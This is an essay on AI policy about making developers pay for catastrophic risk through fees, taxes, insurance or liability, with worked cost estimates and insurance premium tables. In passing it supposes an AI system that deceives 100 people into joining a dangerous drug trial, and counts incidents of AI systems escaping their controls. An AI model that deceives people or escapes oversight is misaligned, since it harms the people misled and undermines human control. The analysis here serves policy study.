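New York charges developers for a share of its AI office's costs, but not for the risk that their models will cause a catastrophe. Several researchers think developers should pay for that risk through taxes, compulsory insurance or stricter liability. A licence fee could in principle also make them pay for it.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three purposes for a tax on AI: to correct harmful activity by pricing it, to redistribute AI's gains and costs, and to fund oversight. Pricing harm and funding oversight are also the two roles of fees on hazardous industries. Redistribution is a separate aim, since a tax on AI profits could pay for retraining workers without changing how anyone builds a model.

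Faivre and Cen list a "regulatory user fee" among the legal forms a tax can take. They describe user fees as charges that firms pay to fund their own oversight, which is cost recovery. But they also group user fees with excise taxes, as charges on an activity "associated with harm", which blurs the distinction between recovering costs and charging for harm, much as Bornstein and Bedi do.

### The case for a price on catastrophic risk

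In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company would take the bet because it counts only its own losses, but Weil considers it a bad bet for everyone else.

That conclusion depends on the value assigned to a life. The Congressional Budget Office's nuclear estimate uses $5 million per death. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected harm of $40 billion, which is less than the company's expected gain of $50 billion. At $10 million per death, the expected harm is $80 billion, which exceeds the gain. Neither figure counts future generations. Weil's general point holds either way, because without a price on the risk the company has no reason to do the calculation.

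In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) adds that regulators are good at requiring precautions that already exist, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. A company that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to look for safety methods that no rule could specify. The case for a price is therefore stronger for AI than for reactors, which regulators know how to make safe.

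*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes requiring developers who train models above a threshold of computing power to buy government cover for disasters too large for private insurers. They would pay a fee for each training run, based on its "effective compute", the number of computing operations adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.

A government agency would estimate the damage from each disaster. To estimate their probabilities, it would regularly survey experts, including the developers, and reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Under this method, respondents give their own estimates and predict what others will answer. They earn the most for answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest.

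Developers would still want to understate the risk. Trout would therefore make sure most respondents were independent, and might ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add more to projects that several developers supported.

Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fee because an owner could reduce it only by choosing a less powerful reactor. A fee based on computing power has much the same weakness. In Trout's sample survey question, respondents estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power, so a careful developer and a careless one would owe the same for models trained with the same amount. Trout does mention individualised fees, and the survey could cover each developer separately, but respondents would then need to know a lot about every company's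 safeguards.

### A thousandfold range

Suppose one group of experts thinks a developer has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Another group thinks it has a 1-in-100 chance of causing $1 trillion. Leaving liability out, the charges would be:

1/10,000 × $100 billion = $10 million a year

1/100 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year

The higher charge is 1,000 times the lower one. Heyes and Liston-Heyes found a range of about 310-fold for an Ontario reactor, and they had decades of reactor operation to draw on.

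A charge of $10 million would cover only 0.1% of the harm if the higher estimate were right. Officials could instead average the estimates, weighting each by how likely they think it is to be correct.

| Chance that the higher estimate is right | Yearly charge |
|---|---|
| 1% | $110 million |
| 10% | $1.01 billion |
| 50% | $5.0 billion |

The lower estimate hardly affects the result, because the higher one accounts for $100 million of the $110 million even when it is given a weight of only 1%. Officials can always produce a price this way, but it mostly depends on how much weight they give the more pessimistic experts.

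Waiting to see whether accidents happen wouldn't settle which estimate is right. If five developers each had a 1-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, there would still be a 60% chance of a decade without one. Officials who initially gave the higher estimate a 10% chance of being right should still give it about 6% after ten safe years, and the charge would fall only to about $640 million.

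Trout's survey method could stop experts from misreporting what they believe, but it could also reward them for a mistake that most of them share. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Faivre and Cen suggest addressing the risks of the largest models with a tax on unusually high profits, which doesn't require an estimate of harm. They acknowledge that such a tax doesn't price particular harms. A profitable developer with excellent safeguards would pay more than a reckless one that was losing money.

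### What insurers would charge

The nearest thing to a market price comes from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), which draws on conversations with insurers. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, but it didn't fund the research. Insurers suggested they might cover AI catastrophes for a premium of 6–10% of the policy limit, the most a policy will pay. The table compares that premium with typical ones for cyber attacks and for technology companies' professional errors.

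| Cover | Premium as a share of the limit | Premium for a $300m policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | 0.05–0.5% | $150,000–$1.5m |
| Technology companies' errors | 0.3–3% | $0.9m–$9m |
| AI catastrophes | 6–10% | $18m–$30m |

Insurers generally aim to pay out 40–60% of premiums in claims, which would make the expected claims on the AI policy about $7 million to $18 million a year. They also charge extra when they can't judge a risk, so the claims they actually expect may be lower. These premiums therefore don't mean that insurers expect a catastrophe every 10 to 17 years.

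The quotes are for cover of no more than a few hundred million dollars. Trout expects that insurers wouldn't offer cover much above $500 million unless the government intervened. Trout would require a few leading developers to carry about $2 billion each in cover for specified catastrophes, and would stop them from using their own insurance subsidiaries. Developers could set up a jointly owned insurer. If they didn't, the government could make the insurance industry form one.

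Even a $2 billion policy would cover little of the harm in question. If a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year, the expected claims on that policy are $20 million a year, or 0.2% of the $10 billion in expected harm. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. The rest of the harm would have to be priced another way, and Trout describes government premiums for it as effectively a Pigouvian tax.

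Nuclear insurance offers some evidence that insurers can judge rare accidents. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report had put it at once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

This only partly counts against Heyes's doubt that anyone in insurance knows the odds. The 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, so insurers may have learned from that accident instead of foreseeing it. Core damage also doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant. How nuclear insurers treat individual plants may be more useful for AI. They inspect each site and add surcharges for weaknesses, and their ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports.

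Cyber insurers also have a fairly good record. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion of insured losses, yet claims across the market came to only 32.4% of premiums. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic. But insurers' profits partly reflect the many catastrophes that cyber policies exclude.

Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they typically included it in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing risks they have recognised and very bad at pricing those they haven't thought of. Insurers know about some AI dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, but knowing about a danger doesn't give them a record of losses from which to calculate a premium.

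### Evidence that could narrow the range

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so regulators can learn from them sooner. Suppose developers report 20 serious incidents a year in which an AI system escapes its controls. If 1 in 2,000 such incidents would lead to a catastrophe, the yearly chance is about 1 in 100. If only 1 in 200,000 would, it is 1 in 10,000. Incident reports can show how many escapes occurred, but investigators would have to estimate how much worse each one could have been, and most of the uncertainty would remain in that estimate.

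Tests before release are probably better at comparing models than at measuring their absolute risk. If one model's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon and another's stop 90%, ten times as many attempts succeed against the second model. That ratio doesn't depend on how many terrorists try. A charge could therefore give developers roughly the right relative reward for better safeguards even if its overall level were badly wrong, provided the tests resembled real attacks.

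A limited release can reveal problems that tests miss. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. Releasing a model to more people is more likely to reveal a problem, but it also exposes more people to that problem.

### Collecting after the harm

Weil prefers liability to a tax on AI risk. A carbon tax makes sense because every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whoever emits it, and a flood victim can't trace the flood to a particular car. In Weil's view, AI differs in both respects, since two models of the same size may pose very different risks and a victim can often identify the system that caused the harm.

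Ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts. Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In one example, a system deceives 100 people into joining a dangerous drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million on top of ordinary compensation.

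The $2 billion award in this example equals the expected harm only if the developer was certain to face such a lawsuit. If it expected a one-in-ten chance of being sued, its expected punitive damages would be $200 million. The award would have to be $20 billion to offset the lower chance of a lawsuit, which could bankrupt many companies. Weil accepts that liability works poorly if smaller incidents are unlikely to give warning of a catastrophe. Courts have also resisted punitive damages that are many times the ordinary compensation.

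Weil's best reply to supporters of a tax is that every policy on AI risk assumes some estimate of the risk. A jury makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed, while a tax official has to make one beforehand. But the official can charge every developer, including those whose first serious failure would be a catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay before any harm occurred. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report, that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless they are also liable for it. Without liability, a company would owe victims nothing, so its insurer would have no risk to price.

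Researchers also disagree about who should pay for losses above the limit of private cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a structure like that of the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power, in which insurers would pay first, then the industry, and the government would cover the rest. The government could ask for something in return, perhaps including payment for the risk it takes on. Weil rejects the nuclear model because limiting liability would free developers from the largest risks, which Weil most wants them to bear.

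Even a developer that paid for all its own risk would do too little research that helped its competitors. Suppose a new safety technique would save each of five developers $4 million a year in charges. The technique would be worth $20 million a year to the five together, but a developer that spent $6 million a year to fund it by itself would lose $2 million a year. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that liability can't solve this problem, and a tax couldn't either. Trout's matching grants for research are meant to solve it.

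### Turning the fee into a price

A licence fee like New York's or the one in the federal bill would need four changes to become an externality price.

- **An explicit statute.** Both texts authorise fees only for administrative costs, so Congress or a state legislature would have to authorise a charge for harm and specify which harms count. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority under its budget procedure, so a charge on harm might be easier to enact than a licensing system.
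- **A rate that responds to precautions.** A developer that cut its risk in half would need to see its charge fall by half. Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for firms that do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that firms may learn to pass the test without reducing the danger.
- **A credit for expected liability.** The credit should equal what victims could expect to recover from the developer or its insurer, not the whole insurance premium, because part of the premium pays for the insurer's costs and profit.
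- **No link to the regulator's budget.** The harm has to set the total, and the regulator shouldn't keep the proceeds.

Suppose a developer has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and victims could recover $20 billion. Its expected harm is $10 million and its expected liability is $2 million, so it would owe a charge of $8 million, on top of its share of the regulator's costs.

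The assessments that the federal bill requires from verifiers could be a cheap way to estimate the risk from the largest developers. But if the fee depended on those estimates, each developer would have a new reason to choose a verifier that produced low ones.

### Would a licence make the price unnecessary?

Weil notes in the AXRP interview that if officials could assess a model's risk perfectly before its release, they could simply decide whether to allow it. If they can't assess the risk, they can't set the right price either. Refusing permission also stops a developer that would be willing to pay to take an unacceptable risk.

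Guerreiro and colleagues argue mathematically for approval over taxes. In their model, developers are more optimistic than society about the harm, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. A tax on actual harm fails because optimistic developers don't expect to pay it. A tax on expected harm would need to correct for each developer's optimism, which developers have a reason to hide. The regulator does better by either allowing release or requiring a limited trial, then approving or withdrawing the AI system based on the trial's results.

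A tax works better in the model than that conclusion suggests. If a developer suffers none of the harm itself, a tax set at the regulator's own estimate of the harm leads it to make the right decisions about full release. Its only mistake is to run the trial on too many people, because it expects good news and so overestimates how useful the trial will be. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Gans in which taxes before release achieve the best outcome, though that paper doesn't assume that developers have private beliefs about the harm.

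To approve a model, a regulator has to know whether its benefits exceed its harm, whereas a developer facing the right tax can judge the benefits itself. Weil accepts that uncertainty about the benefits might justify a tax even if officials could measure the risk perfectly.

Approved AI systems can still do harm. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, some uncertainty remains after the trial, and the regulator approves a release whenever the benefits outweigh the remaining expected harm. The developer then pays nothing for that harm.

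Suppose a licensing authority refuses any model with more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A developer whose model is exactly at the limit imposes $10 million of expected harm a year on other people. Spending $2 million to reduce the chance to 1 in 100,000 would cut that expected harm by $9 million, but the licence gives the developer no reason to do so because its model already qualifies.

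If the authority lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000, another developer might have to spend $50 million to meet it, far more than the $9 million of harm this would prevent. A charge equal to the expected harm would lead the developer with the cheap safeguard to buy it and the other to pay the $10 million charge. Supporters of a price are therefore right that, in principle, a licence doesn't replace a price.

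The authority would have to tell a 1-in-10,000 risk from a 1-in-100,000 risk. If it can't, the charge will reward developers for persuading officials that their models are safer. A licence needs less precision, except for models close to the limit. The value of adding a price therefore depends on whether tests can reliably rank the models that pass.

If they can't, a rough charge based on the scale of a developer's operations might still discourage it from releasing powerful models too quickly or widely. Trout makes a similar point about crude insurance premiums, which can affect how much risky business a company does even if they don't make it more careful. For the worst risks, the power to refuse a licence matters more, because the price could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and the harm could be permanent.

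Weil suggests combining the two approaches. A regulator would estimate how much harm a model could do, and the developer could release it only if an insurer would cover that amount at a price the developer could afford. This works for harms insurers can cover. If the regulator required $100 billion of cover, no developer could buy it, and the rule would amount to a ban.

The choice is still hypothetical in New York and under the federal bill, because developers only have to register.

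### Paying the fee and paying for the risk

Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as a "moral license" to continue a harmful practice. This isn't much of a problem if the tax equals the harm, since the tax allows companies to pay and carry on, but it is a bigger one if the payment is far below the harm. A $2 million share of an AI office's costs would be 20% of the lower risk price calculated above and 0.02% of the higher one.

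Faivre and Cen don't offer evidence that AI developers have reacted this way. A developer's lawyers would also know that paying for the office doesn't settle a claim for damages, because the RAISE Act leaves ordinary liability in place. Legislators may be more likely to believe mistakenly that developers have already paid for the risk, and they might then see less need for insurance requirements or stronger liability.

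Nuclear reactor owners paid a small indemnity fee under a law that also limited their liability, so they had some grounds for thinking that the government had taken over part of the risk. AI developers would have similar grounds if Congress combined a modest fee with a cap on damages. Congress could avoid this by stating in the statute that the fee covers only administrative costs and doesn't reduce anyone's liability.
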